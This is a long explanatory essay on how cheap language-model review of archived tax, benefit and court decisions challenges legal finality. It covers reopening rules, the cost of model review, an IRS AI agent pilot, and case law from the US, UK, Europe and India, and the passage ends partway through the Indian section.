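# When cheap AI review reopens decisions that were meant to be final

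## What a final decision is and what cheap AI review changes

Public authorities decide huge numbers of individual cases, such as tax assessments, benefit awards and visas. Universities do the same when they grant degrees, and online platforms when they take down posts. After a time, most of these decisions count as settled, including the wrong ones. This is partly for legal reasons, but a good part of the reason was cost, because no authority could pay staff to reread all its closed files. Language models can now read such files for a few dollars each, often much less. An authority can therefore look for its old mistakes in bulk, but in doing so it can also wrongly flag many correct decisions.

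In an invented but ordinary case, a benefit agency awards a woman a disability benefit in 2018. A clerk scans her file, about forty pages of forms, doctors' reports and letters, and closes it. In 2026 the agency runs a language model over its archive. The model processes her file in seconds and outputs one line: a letter from her employer, on page 23, puts her last working day two months after the start date of her benefit. The agency may have overpaid her for two months. Or the employer may have counted unused holiday as working time, and the clerk may have known that and paid correctly. The model's line is a *flag*, a signal that a past decision may be wrong, but nobody has yet confirmed an error. If the clerk was right, it is a *false flag*.

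### Four procedures that look alike

The woman's award is a *final decision*, meaning one that nobody can still appeal in the ordinary way and that people may rely on. Under the US Social Security regulation in eCFR's *Reopening and revising determinations and decisions*, for example, a person who does not ask for further review in time loses the right to it, and the decision becomes final. The deadline is usually 60 days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Reopening and Revising Determinations and Decisions*. The same regulation still lets the agency reopen and revise a decision that is "otherwise final and binding".

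An *appeal* comes before that point. A dissatisfied claimant can ask for review within the period without giving any special reason, and someone else then decides the case again. For the woman in the example, that period ended in 2018.

A *reopening* is a fresh look at a final decision that can change its result. The agency may start one on its own initiative, or the person concerned may ask for one. In both cases the law requires a *ground for reopening*, such as fraud or new evidence, and often sets a limitation period, after which the decision can no longer be reopened. The flag on page 23 could lead to a reopening, but whether the agency may act on it after eight years depends on those conditions. Reopenings can also help claimants. If the agency ran the same model over its refusals, the model would flag some claims that the agency had wrongly refused.

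A *new case about the same matter* may be barred by *res judicata*, Latin for "a matter already judged". The rule would have applied if the agency had refused the woman in 2018 and she had let the appeal period pass, then applied again with the same papers. The Social Security Administration's *Administrative Res Judicata* lists three conditions: an earlier decision must concern the same party, rest on the same facts and issues, and have become final. The rule's stated purpose is to spare the agency from considering the same claim repeatedly. An agency judge who finds all three conditions met should normally dismiss the request for a hearing, but has some discretion.

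In an example from the agency's guidance, a man applies for a retirement benefit, the agency refuses because his earnings record falls short, and he does not contest the refusal. After his death, his widow claims a widow's benefit and argues that his record was sufficient, but she brings no new evidence. The agency decides her own claim but does not reopen the question of his record.

New and material evidence lifts this bar, and so does a change in the law. When the agency introduced new medical criteria for mental impairments in January 2017, people with older refusals could apply again and get a decision on the merits even if they had no new facts. Their old refusals still stood, and any payment would be based on the new application alone unless the conditions for reopening the earlier one were also met. A person could therefore win the new case and still miss out on years of back payments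 that reopening the old one might have brought.

The last type of review is the *routine check of present entitlement*, which doesn't reopen the original decision. The Social Security Administration evaluates people on disability benefits "from time to time" to see whether they still qualify, under a rule in its *We may conduct a review*. The test is medical improvement since the award. In one of the agency's worked examples, a claimant with bad veins in the legs has had an operation and has gone from 246 pounds to 220. The claimant feels less discomfort but can still stand or walk only occasionally. The benefit continues because the claimant's capacity for work hasn't improved along with their health. If it had, the benefit could have stopped without anyone having to find fault with the original award.

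News that an authority is "using AI to review old cases" could mean routine checks or reopened decisions, and the difference matters greatly to the person concerned. The authority needs no ground for reopening to check whether the woman is still disabled in 2026, but it does need one to demand that she return two months of payments from 2018.

An old decision may also turn out not to be final. A Social Security claimant who lacked the mental competence to appeal, and had nobody legally responsible for the claim, can get the appeal period extended no matter how many years have passed. The old decision then was never properly final, so the reopening rules don't apply. A program that sorts an archive by date alone would misclassify such cases.

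### What a mass re-review needs

*Mass re-review* means rechecking a whole population of closed decisions, usually by machine first. To do this, an authority needs four things: stored records, a reviewer to read them, a rule to test them against, and legal power to act on the results. AI has made the reviewer far cheaper and helps somewhat with the records and the rule, but it does not change the legal power.

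A model can search scanned pages that an ordinary database query could not, but it cannot read records that somebody threw away. To judge whether evidence is new, a reviewer must know what evidence the first decision-maker had, which is why the Social Security Administration warns its judges that they may have to obtain the old claim file. And if the agency kept the award letter but lost the medical report, a sound award will look as if it was made without evidence.

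Rules change, so the reviewer has to test each decision against the right version. The Social Security Administration lists twelve common changes that affect whether an old disability decision still blocks a new claim. They include changes to the rules for heart, lung, immune and mental conditions, and most have their own cut-off date. A model that tested a 2014 award for a mental impairment against the 2017 criteria could flag a decision that was correct when the agency made it. Models are good at finding the older text if someone has kept it and told them to use it. They are less useful when the rule is vague. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who is otherwise very optimistic about automating such work, concedes in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate.

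Statute sets the legal power to reopen a decision. Faster review with AI does not extend a limitation period or turn a weak ground for reopening into a good one. Any *repose* the law grants, meaning the protection of being left alone after a set time even if the decision was wrong, applies whether an AI system or a clerk flagged the decision.

### The cost of reading a million files

The change in the price of review can be calculated for one million closed files of 40 pages each, assuming a human reviewer needs an hour per file.

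AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text of about four characters. A page of a PDF typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*, and the model also receives an image of each page, which costs extra. The software company Stream, in *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, puts the image at up to about 4,800 tokens on newer models. At the top of both ranges, a page uses 7,800 tokens and the 40-page file uses 312,000. The model's output is assumed to use another 2,000.

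Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that price on 9 November 2026, and it still stood in Anthropic's *Pricing* on 1 December. For one file:

- Reading: 312,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $2.496
- Writing: 2,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.08
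- Together: $2.576

Reviewing a million files therefore costs about $2.58 million. Anthropic charges half price for batch work that can wait, as a re-review of old files surely can, and its smaller models cost even less.

| Reader | One file | One million files |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, standard price | $2.58 | $2.58 million |
| Fable 5.2, batch price | $1.29 | $1.29 million |
| Opus 5.5, batch price | $0.64 | $644,000 |
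| Sonnet 5.5, batch price | $0.32 | $322,000 |
| Human reviewer | 1 hour | 1 million hours |

A million hours is about 556 years of work for one person, at 1,800 hours a year. Even at the highest price in the table, the model is cheaper than a human reviewer whose time costs more than $2.58 an hour.

These figures could change considerably without affecting that result. If Fable wrote 20,000 tokens per file on a hard case, the standard price would rise to about $3.30. Restricting processing to the United States adds 10 percent. An authority that already holds its files as plain text can lower the price by leaving out the page images. At 1,500 tokens a page, Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, could read all million files in batch for about $3,500, though a model in that class may well miss things that Fable would catch. These prices are not unique to Anthropic, since OpenAI has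 listed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at the same rates for short prompts as Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

The table includes only the cost of reading the files. It leaves out scanning paper files, testing the system before anyone relies on it, and, more importantly, having people check the flags. If the model flags 5 percent of the files and a person spends an hour on each, checking them takes 50,000 hours, or 28 working years. At 20 percent, it takes 111 working years. How much of this time is wasted depends on the flags' *precision*, the share of them that turn out to be right. The hour covers only a second reading. Reopening a decision also requires a notice to the person affected, time for a reply, a new decision, and quite possibly an appeal.

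So deciding, rather than reading, becomes the bottleneck. Ohm makes a similar distinction for companies that must comply with regulation. He expects the cost of checking documents against rules to fall almost to zero, but excludes steps that require people to deliberate or consult one another, which "cannot be fully automated, by definition". His essay does not discuss old government files, but the distinction applies to them well enough, because a hearing is the kind of step he excludes.

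Staff numbers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, show how scarce deciders can be. Its workforce fell from 100,000 to about 75,000 during 2025, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) found its headcount mostly unchanged by October.

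A person who receives a notice of reopening can also use cheap AI to draft an objection. In *Hyperlaw* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that when legal costs fall for both parties in a private lawsuit, the claimant holds out for a larger settlement, the defendant offers less, and more disputes end up in court. Thompson thinks overwhelmed courts may respond with higher filing fees or stricter rules on who can sue. If benefit and tax disputes follow the same pattern, an authority could spend part of its savings from AI review on contested cases, and people with good objections could face longer queues or new fees.

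### Data matching, risk scores and models that read

Authorities checked cases by machine long before language models, and the older tools work quite differently.

*Data matching* compares entries in one database with entries in another, such as the income a person declared to a benefit office and the income an employer reported to the tax office. The program flags any mismatch. It needs no training and its logic is easy to explain, but it can compare only what someone has typed into a field, and two fields can differ for innocent reasons. In the disability award example, matching would work only if the agency held the employer's payroll dates as data.

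A *statistical risk score* is a number showing how closely a new case resembles past cases that turned out badly, produced by a model trained on cases with known outcomes. Money's account of a government audit report describes an IRS tool of this type, which assesses tax returns after training on historical audit data. FedScoop found another in the agency's inventory of AI uses, which weighs the outputs of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud for a person to review. A score can rank a million files by suspicion, but it does not identify the mistake in any one of them, and it reflects earlier auditors' habits in choosing whom to audit.

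*Language models* can take in the whole file, including letters and medical reports that were never entered as data. They can quote the sentence on page 23 and name the rule it seems to break, so a human reviewer has something specific to check. They can also misread the letter or cite a rule that does not exist, and sound just as confident. Much of the experience with checking cases in bulk comes from matching, scoring or human reviewers, and error rates from those methods are a poor guide to how often a language model will be wrong.

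An authority may chain the three together. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports one such chain, which Jim Clifford, the IRS's director of return integrity and compliance services, described on 13 November 2026. Machine-learning models pick out anomalies in tax returns. The agency then groups those returns and compares them with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. For the next stage, the IRS is piloting an AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself. The agent would organize the correspondence with the taxpayer, read and summarize the pages the taxpayer sends in, "build a case", and pass it to an employee who decides. Clifford gave no date for deployment but said the agency would extend the tool to other areas once it had proved effective.

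The pilot concerns suspected fraud in tax returns. It is not a general re-review of closed tax years, and Clifford described no plan for one. The technology is relevant because reading a taxpayer's reply and assembling a case for a human to decide is most of what a machine would do in a re-review of old files.

It also raises a doubt about how much the employee who makes the final decision really decides. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), imagines a taxpayer who answers an identity check with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary reads "address documents provided", and the employee, working through a queue, leaves the hold on her return in place. Clifford's public remarks don't make clear whether employees will see the original pages or only the summary. If they see only the summary, a person formally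 makes the decision, but the software has already determined what evidence that person considers. The hour per flag in the calculation above is the time someone needs to open the file and review it.

Outsiders may have trouble learning which of these tools an authority uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), the audit body of the US Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS as of summer 2025, including help in selecting returns for audit. But GAO also found that the agency's own inventory omitted several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases.

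## Why the law closes decisions, and which reasons survive cheap review

The law closes decisions partly because checking them is expensive, but judges and legal scholars have long given other reasons too. Some of these depend on how hard it used to be to examine an old case, so they weaken as the price of review falls. Others concern what reopening a decision does to the person it affects, and cheaper review doesn't make that easier to bear. If cost were the only reason, cheap AI review would remove it, and legislators could repeal most time limits.

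### Lost evidence and slow claimants

A much-quoted US explanation of time limits comes from *Order of Railroad Telegraphers v. Railway Express Agency, Inc* (1944), a Supreme Court case about pay. In 1930 an express company told railway station agents individually that it would pay them $5 per carload for certain shipments, although a 1917 collective agreement set other terms. Their union objected, and the dispute went to a federal adjustment board and then to the courts, where the company argued that the claims were too old. The Court explained that limitation periods prevent surprise claims that "slumber until evidence has been lost, memories have faded, and witnesses have disappeared". It added that even a person with a just claim must warn the other side in time. The agents still won, because their union had pressed the claim from the start.

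AI weakens the argument that evidence gets lost only where the authority stored the whole record. If the benefit agency in the earlier example kept everything its clerk saw in 2018, a reviewer in 2026 can judge the award on the same papers. But in 2018 the woman could have cleared up the letter on page 23 by calling her employer. By 2026 the employer may have gone out of business, and whoever counted her unused holiday as working time may not remember her. Her explanation isn't in the record because nobody asked for it. A complete archive can therefore leave the two sides less equal than before, because it preserves the agency's evidence but not hers.

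Cheap review makes the duty to act promptly more demanding for authorities. When checking a file took an hour of staff time, an agency had a fair excuse for not doing it twice. An agency that can recheck an award for $2.58 in the month after making it has a much weaker excuse for raising the mistake eight years later. This is an argument for shorter limitation periods on new decisions. The old excuse still holds for decisions that predate the technology, which might justify one late review but hardly a standing power to keep reviewing.

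For individuals, the duty depends on what they could have known. If the agency wrongly refused someone because a clerk overlooked a medical report, that person may never have seen the file, so it makes little sense to blame them for waiting.

### What people build on a decision

In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes found the usual reasons for letting legal rights lapse with time weak. He called the loss of evidence a secondary matter and asked why peace between the parties should be more desirable after twenty years than before. He looked instead at the person who gains from the passage of time. He argued that people become attached to what they have long enjoyed as their own and will resent losing it, however they came by it. One of his examples was a man who had openly used a path across someone else's land for twenty years. Holmes considered the landowner's neglect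 relevant only as a reply to the landowner's complaint.

The woman with the disability award may have relied on it to sign a lease, or turned down a job she could have managed part-time. Lawyers call such plans *settled expectations*. Reopening the award would disrupt them whether a clerk or a language model found the mistake, so this reason for keeping decisions final still holds when review is cheap.

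The argument from reliance has limits, because people's expectations depend partly on the rules. An authority could reduce reliance on future awards by warning in every award letter that it would recheck the decision for ten years. But if most awards are correct, most of the people who held back from spending their money because of the warning would do so needlessly.

Reliance is a good reason to let people keep what they have, but it does little to justify letting an authority keep what it should have paid. A person whom the agency wrongly refused has seldom made plans that depend on the refusal, and the agency has at most made a budget. A time limit that blocks corrections in both cases therefore needs some further justification.

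### The cost of arguing twice

The more time officials and courts spend on old cases, the less they have for new ones. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, the Harvard law professor and economist Kaplow (2015) also counts the burden of proceedings on the people involved, including their time, hassle and stress.

The people whose files are reopened can easily spend more time on the review than the agency does. In the earlier example, 5 percent of a million files were flagged. If the agency wrote to all 50,000 people, and each spent ten hours finding old papers and writing an answer, they would together spend 500,000 hours, ten times what the agency's staff would need to read the same files a second time. People can use AI to draft their replies, but they still have to find old documents, such as a lease from 2018.

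Cheap AI review therefore weakens cost as a reason not to search old decisions far more than it weakens cost as a reason not to reopen them. An authority could search its whole archive and still reopen only the cases where the error is large and easy to prove.

### Officials who can reopen anything

In 1950 the Romanian state took a house in Bucharest from Dan Brumărescu's parents without compensation. A court ruled in December 1993 that the taking had been unlawful, and the judgment became final. Brumărescu regained possession of the house, stopped paying rent on his flat there and started paying land tax. But Romania's Procurator-General, who could challenge any final judgment at any time, challenged this one, and the Supreme Court quashed it in March 1995. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Brumărescu v. Romania* (1999), found unanimously that this violated his rights to a fair trial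 and to property.

Anna Ryabykh, a Russian villager, had lost most of the value of her life savings to inflation. In June 1998 a district court awarded her about 134,000 roubles, nobody appealed, and the judgment became final. The president of the regional court, who was not a party to the case, then asked his own court's governing body to set the judgment aside on the ground that the judge had misread the law. It did so in March 1999 without telling her about the hearing. The district court ended up ruling on the case six times, and the dispute ended only when the government bought her a flat in 2002.

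In *Case of Ryabykh v. Russia* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that the later payment did not erase three years of legal uncertainty. It ruled that higher courts may correct judicial errors and miscarriages of justice, but that the mere possibility of "two views on the subject" does not justify a new examination. Departures from finality require "circumstances of a substantial and compelling character". The judges also objected that the official had no time limit for challenging judgments, which left them open indefinitely.

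Romania's government later told the European Court of Human Rights that Romania had changed its procedure code after *Brumărescu* to abolish this kind of review. The court has since applied the principles of both cases to a dispute over a Romanian county court's decision of December 2021. Both rulings protect court judgments. An agency's benefit award does not automatically get the same protection, but the danger the rulings describe does not depend on who made the original decision.

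Cheap review could make that danger worse. The Russian official had to obtain a file, read it and find a fault. A language model can do this for everybody's files. Suppose a typical closed decision has a 5 percent chance of containing an arguable flaw, and an adult has twenty closed decisions on record, from tax years to parking permits. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty decisions contains one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An official who wanted to make trouble for a particular journalist would usually find an arguable flaw without having to invent one.

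Kaplow points out that governments can harass opponents with long, expensive proceedings even when exoneration is almost certain. He also quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought people would gladly see even the smallest injustices repressed if they did not fear "trusting the magistrate with so unlimited an amount of power over individuals".

An authority that rereads every file under one published rule has less room for spite than an official who picks files by name. But staff can check only some of the flagged files, so someone has to choose which to pursue. Unless a rule also governs that choice, officials can still single people out at this later stage.

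### The case for correcting old mistakes

None of these arguments makes a wrong decision correct. Someone an agency refused by mistake goes without money every month. Someone who was overpaid has taken money from other taxpayers, even if innocently. Two people with identical medical conditions can have different incomes because one clerk read page 23 and another didn't.

Kaplow offers a way to weigh such gains. He sets it out for decisions that permit or forbid something, but it carries over fairly well to benefit awards:

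Net gain = gains from correcting wrong approvals + gains from correcting wrong refusals − losses from turning right decisions into wrong ones − the added cost of the process

AI lowers the last item and raises the first two by finding more errors. It can also raise the third, because an imperfect review will overturn some correct decisions. For closed decisions, the formula should also include the losses of people who had planned around a mistaken result.

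The gains can be large compared with the cost of reading. Suppose the agency should have paid a disabled man $800 a month since 2018. After eight years he has missed $76,800, enough for the agency to have a model read almost 30,000 files at $2.58 each. An economist would not count all of that sum as a gain, because the payment moves money from taxpayers to the man. But Kaplow values accurate compensation for people who cannot easily bear a loss, and he mentions disability claims under social insurance as a case where that analysis applies.

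His other main argument gives less support to mass re-review. Much of the value of accuracy comes from how people behave beforehand because they expect courts and agencies to get things right. Reopening an award from 2018 cannot change what anyone did then, so it can improve behavior only if people expect similar reviews of what they do now. More generally, the benefits of greater accuracy vary greatly by context (Kaplow 1998, *Accuracy in Adjudication*).

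Review can also improve the original decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the prospect of an appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, and does so at low cost when they can foresee which decisions would provoke one. Mass re-review would extend this pressure to decisions that nobody appeals. Clerks who expect a machine to reread their files might read them more carefully, but they might also protect themselves by demanding more documents from every applicant.

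In an earlier article, *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that litigants often know when a decision about them is wrong, and that ordinary appeals make good use of this knowledge. The higher tribunal hears only the cases litigants bring, which keeps costs down. Shavell gives the same reason for letting the disappointed party, and not the tribunal, start an appeal.

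In mass re-review, by contrast, the authority starts the process and knows only what is in the file, while the woman knows about her unused holiday. Cheap reading weakens Shavell's point about cost but not his point about information. However, hardly anyone appeals an award that is too generous, and people cannot appeal against mistakes they never notice. A search by the authority can add the most by finding these errors.

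Once an authority has found an error, leaving it uncorrected also becomes a moral choice. If staff confirm that the agency wrongly refused a man money in 2018, and the agency still relies on the deadline, it is choosing to leave him without that money. An authority could avoid the embarrassment by never searching, but deliberate ignorance is not much better.

### Wrongful convictions and DNA

The argument over finality has been most bitter in criminal law, where a mistake can lead to decades in prison or execution. In the United States, a state prisoner who has exhausted ordinary appeals can ask a federal court for *habeas corpus*, a review of whether the state is holding the prisoner lawfully.

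The law professor Paul Bator argued in 1963 that no procedure can guarantee the truth, because a second court may also err and a third can always doubt the second. He thought federal courts should ask whether the prisoner had received a full and fair process, and not reconsider guilt. An innocent prisoner who had been treated fairly could still ask the governor for clemency. Bator also feared that judges would feel less responsible if they knew someone else would always have the last word, which is nearly the opposite of Shavell's prediction.

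Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion in the railway case, had made a similar point about his own court in *Brown v. Allen*, writing that "we are infallible only because we are final" (quoted in Simple Justice's *The Limits of Infallibility*, 2016). But in *Fay v. Noia*, decided the same year as Bator's article, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let "conventional notions of finality" prevent full federal review of prisoners' constitutional rights.

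Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, thought both approaches paid too little attention to whether the prisoner had committed the crime. In 1970 he proposed that prisoners who raise a constitutional complaint should usually also have to make a plausible claim of innocence. Scholars still disagree about how far his proposal supports a prisoner who is innocent but cannot point to a constitutional violation.

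DNA testing challenged these theories. Since 1989 it has cleared hundreds of convicted people in the United States, including some who had lost every ordinary appeal. Bator's doubt about second opinions made sense as long as the later court had no better access to the truth than the jury, but a DNA test often gave it better access. Evidence could even become more useful with time, because a stored swab that was of little use to investigators in 1985 could identify or exclude a suspect ten years later. As with paper files, this worked only where somebody had kept the material.

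US law has accommodated such cases only in part. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 generally gives state prisoners one year to file a federal habeas petition. In *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013), the Supreme Court let prisoners with strong proof of innocence file after that deadline. The prisoner must show that, given the new evidence, probably no reasonable juror would have voted to convict. This showing only allows a federal court to consider a constitutional claim about the trial. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court left open whether innocence alone would entitle a prisoner facing execution to federal relief.

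Lawyers remain divided over these limits. In an exchange recounted on Simple Justice, one lawyer wrote that the 1996 act had "castrated" habeas corpus, while Judge Richard Kopf defended the act as a political judgment that such proceedings cannot go on forever. Roko argues in *Finality, Habeas, Innocence, and the Death Penalty* that courts have too often put finality above fairness, most clearly when they refuse to consider a condemned prisoner's claim of innocence on its merits.

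A language model that rereads a trial record mostly offers another reading of facts the jury already had, whereas a DNA test adds a new fact. This raises Bator's question of why anyone should trust the second reading over the first. But if the model finds something nobody used, such as a police note naming an alibi witness 3,000 pages into a box of documents, a lawyer can check the note and look for the witness without having to trust the model's judgment. This kind of search is probably the most helpful use of cheap AI review for organizations that investigate wrongful convictions.

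### High cost as an unwritten protection

Expense has also protected people in ways that no statute mentions, as the law professor Harry Surden described in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). Lawmakers often leave an intrusion legal because it is too expensive for anyone to carry out on a large scale, so the expense protects people as a legal right would. When a new technology removes the expense, the protection disappears without any vote or court ruling.

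In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated a similar drop in the cost of police surveillance. By their estimate, following a suspect covertly by car cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. They proposed a rule of thumb that courts should see a threat to privacy when a new method is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. If a human reviewer spends an hour on a file at a cost of $50, a model that reads it for $2.58 is about nineteen times cheaper.

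The Supreme Court recognized a version of this idea in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Much of such a record may already be public, scattered across courthouses and police stations, but the court let the FBI refuse because a compiled record exposes a person far more than papers somebody would have to hunt down. It called the protection people get from their records being scattered "practical obscurity".

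The FBI case was about disclosure to outsiders, whereas a benefit agency already lawfully holds its own closed files. But an agency that holds a file hasn't necessarily read it, and that used to matter a great deal. In *Surveillance of the Past in the AI Archive*, Fine notes that many historical archives go almost unused, partly because working in them is expensive. He expects AI agents that can read every document in an archive, and calls the resulting "surveillance of the past" a prospect "both seductive and terrifying". His subject is historical research, but an agency has more power over the people in its files than a historian does.

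The reply is that high review costs protect people arbitrarily. Suppose two neighbors were each overpaid $2,000 in the same year, but the first neighbor's office scanned its files early and the second's left them in boxes. The cost of reviewing paper files protects only the second neighbor, for reasons unrelated to need or honesty. Older data matching had the same bias, because it could more easily catch an employee whose wages were in a database than someone whose income appeared only in letters. High costs also protected agencies from claims by people they had wrongly refused.

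This reply refutes the claim that people have a right to have their files go unread, but it doesn't show that authorities should be free to act on everything they find. A legislature may have set no deadline for reopening because reopening was rare and laborious. If so, cheap review gives the authority much more power than the legislature had in mind. An explicit look-back window would protect both neighbors equally, and lawmakers could set a longer one for payments that the authority owes.

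### Should every rule apply perfectly?

Mass re-review is also part of a wider debate about perfect enforcement, the idea that technology could catch or prevent every breach of a rule. In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published by Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster rejects the idea because he thinks constant enforcement would weaken people's own judgment and invite abuse by whoever controls the system. He also makes a good case for it. Legislatures presumably pass laws because they want people to follow them, and a machine could treat everyone alike. If cameras fined every driver who went one mile per hour over the limit, angry voters would soon force their representatives to change the limit.

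The argument from angry voters is weak when applied to past conduct. A driver fined for speeding today can slow down tomorrow, and a legislature can raise the speed limit next year. But someone who filled in a form in 2018, when clerks accepted a loose reading of one question, cannot go back and change the answer.

*Automated law enforcement* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2025) warns of overenforcement, of laws that become harder to change, and of added power for digital companies and possibly the executive. Von Ungern-Sternberg wants societies to think hard before they move from reacting to breaches to preventing them, as with upload filters and cars that start only for a sober driver. She sees human review as one safeguard. Mass re-review reacts to past events, but like these preventive measures, it is meant to miss nothing.

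*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) questions a belief behind that ambition, that AI could refine legal rules until each case has a single correct answer. Some old files contain plain errors, such as a wrong date or a sum that doesn't add up. In others, the decision depended on whether a claimant could do "suitable" work, and two careful clerks might have disagreed about that in 2018. A model that reaches a different answer from the original clerk's in such a case has found a disagreement, which would not be enough to reopen a final judgment under the *Ryabykh* ruling.

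## When a tax or benefit decision may be reopened, and whether an AI finding is enough

An authority can usually correct a tax or benefit decision fairly freely while it is fresh. Later it needs a better reason, and eventually it can often act only if the person cheated. These are the main limits on corrections that would cost the person money:

| System | Shortest limit | Longer limit | Longest limit |
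|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 3 years from filing, for any reason | 6 years, if the taxpayer left out income worth more than 25% of the gross income reported | None, for a fraudulent return or no return |
| UK income tax | 4 years from the end of the tax year, if the taxpayer's papers did not reveal the shortfall in time | 6 years, if the taxpayer was careless | 20 years, if the taxpayer acted deliberately |
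| US Social Security | 12 months from the first notice, for any reason | 4 years, for good cause | None, for fraud or similar fault |
| US Medicare claims | 1 year from the decision, for any reason | 4 years, for good cause | None, for fraud or similar fault |

The U.S. Code's *Limitations on assessment and collection* sets the three-year US tax limit. *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Tooth* (Briggs and Sales, 2021) sets out the UK limits, and a separate twelve-year limit covers some offshore income. The Social Security periods come from the Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening*. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for older and disabled people with little money, has a shorter good-cause period of two years under the Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening* (1980). Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled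 people, has used much the same periods since at least 1982, when they were in the Social Security Administration's *Conditions Under Which a Determination or Decision May Be Reopened* (1982).

Meeting the deadline is often not enough to reopen a decision. If a language model rereads a closed file and reaches a different result from the clerk, it may have found a document the clerk never saw, which could be new evidence, or an obvious error, such as a wrongly copied birth date. Or it may only have weighed the same papers differently, which is a second opinion. Legal systems differ a good deal in how they treat second opinions.

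### US tax: how much, and with what intent

For three years after a taxpayer files a return, the IRS needs no special ground to assess more tax. Its staff can disagree with the taxpayer, and an AI model's reading of the return can prompt them to, though a separate rule restricts repeat inspections of a taxpayer's books. After three years, even excellent new evidence is not enough by itself. The IRS must show that the taxpayer left a large amount off the return or committed fraud, or rely on one of several narrower exceptions.

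The IRS has six years to assess more tax if a taxpayer who reported $80,000 of gross income left out more than $20,000. For income from certain foreign assets, leaving out more than $5,000 is enough. But under the U.S. Code, an omitted amount generally does not count if the return or an attached statement disclosed it clearly enough for the IRS to understand what it was. Suppose a taxpayer attached a note explaining why they thought a $30,000 payment was tax-free, and a model first finds the note in year five. The IRS is too late, because the taxpayer disclosed the payment when they filed. This exception does not protect taxpayers who overstated what they had paid for something they sold.

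### UK tax: a second opinion can count as a discovery

In January 2009, Raymond Tooth's accountants prepared a tax return that used an avoidance scheme called Romangate. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, thought from the start that the scheme did not work and that he owed almost half a million pounds more. HMRC had a year to open an enquiry into the return, but it used the wrong statutory power to do so, and the return became final no later than the end of 2010. In October 2014, HMRC sent him a *discovery assessment*, a new tax bill based on an officer's discovery that the earlier assessment was too low.

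The Court of Appeal held that nobody had discovered anything in 2014, because HMRC had held the same view since 2009. Tribunals had also developed a doctrine that a discovery went "stale" if HMRC didn't act on it promptly. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that doctrine, as the law firm Travers Smith reported. According to Macfarlanes' *pulling the tooth out no concept of staleness*, HMRC can have all the facts for years, or delay acting on a discovery, and still issue an assessment within the time limit. *Tooth*, by the accountants BKL, points out that an individual officer makes the discovery, so a second officer can discover what a colleague already knew.

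An officer does not need a new fact either. In *Charlton* (2012), which the first tribunal followed in Mr Tooth's case, the Upper Tribunal held that a change of opinion can be a discovery if the officer acts honestly and reasonably. An officer persuaded by a model's analysis of an old return would therefore probably have made a discovery.

Other conditions provide much of the protection that this seems to deny a careful taxpayer. Unless the taxpayer was careless or acted deliberately, HMRC can use a discovery only if its officer could not reasonably have been expected to notice the shortfall before the enquiry period ended. The statutory list of what the officer is presumed to have had, quoted by Briggs and Sales, covers the return, its accompanying documents, and anything an officer could reasonably have inferred from them. If a model finds an error in year three that was plain from the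 return itself, HMRC is usually too late. But if the model finds the error by comparing the return with a bank's records, HMRC may still be in time, even if it had those records all along, because the taxpayer hadn't supplied them.

HMRC also cannot avoid the consequences of what a return says by having software read it. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Tooth*, a return means the same thing whether or not a computer reads it first, so HMRC had to take account of the explanations in the form's free-text boxes.

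It is less clear whether software could make the discovery without an officer. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration*, Daly (2024), a tax law scholar at King's College London, notes that the Finance Act 2020 lets a computer perform tasks that earlier law gave to officers, including opening audits that reach back up to 20 years. That is hard to reconcile with *Tooth*, which treats a discovery as something that happens in an officer's mind. The Tax Journal's *no concept of staleness* (2021) also describes the test as subjective. HMRC would avoid the problem by having an officer read the file and form a view before it sends a bill.

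### India: no change of opinion, but a risk flag may do

Indian law has a much firmer rule against reopening a tax assessment because of a change of opinion. In *Commissioner of Income Tax v. Kelvinator of India* (2010), the Supreme Court of India held that a tax officer may reassess a return but may not use reassessment to review an earlier decision. The officer needs tangible material showing that income escaped tax, not merely a different opinion. The court thought that officers could reopen assessments arbitrarily without this limit.

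In 2021, Parliament rewrote the procedure. An officer now needs "information" suggesting that income escaped tax. The statute lists what counts, including information produced under the tax board's risk management strategy. In practice, that includes flags from computer systems that match and score data. The officer must normally send the information to the taxpayer and consider any reply before reopening the assessment.

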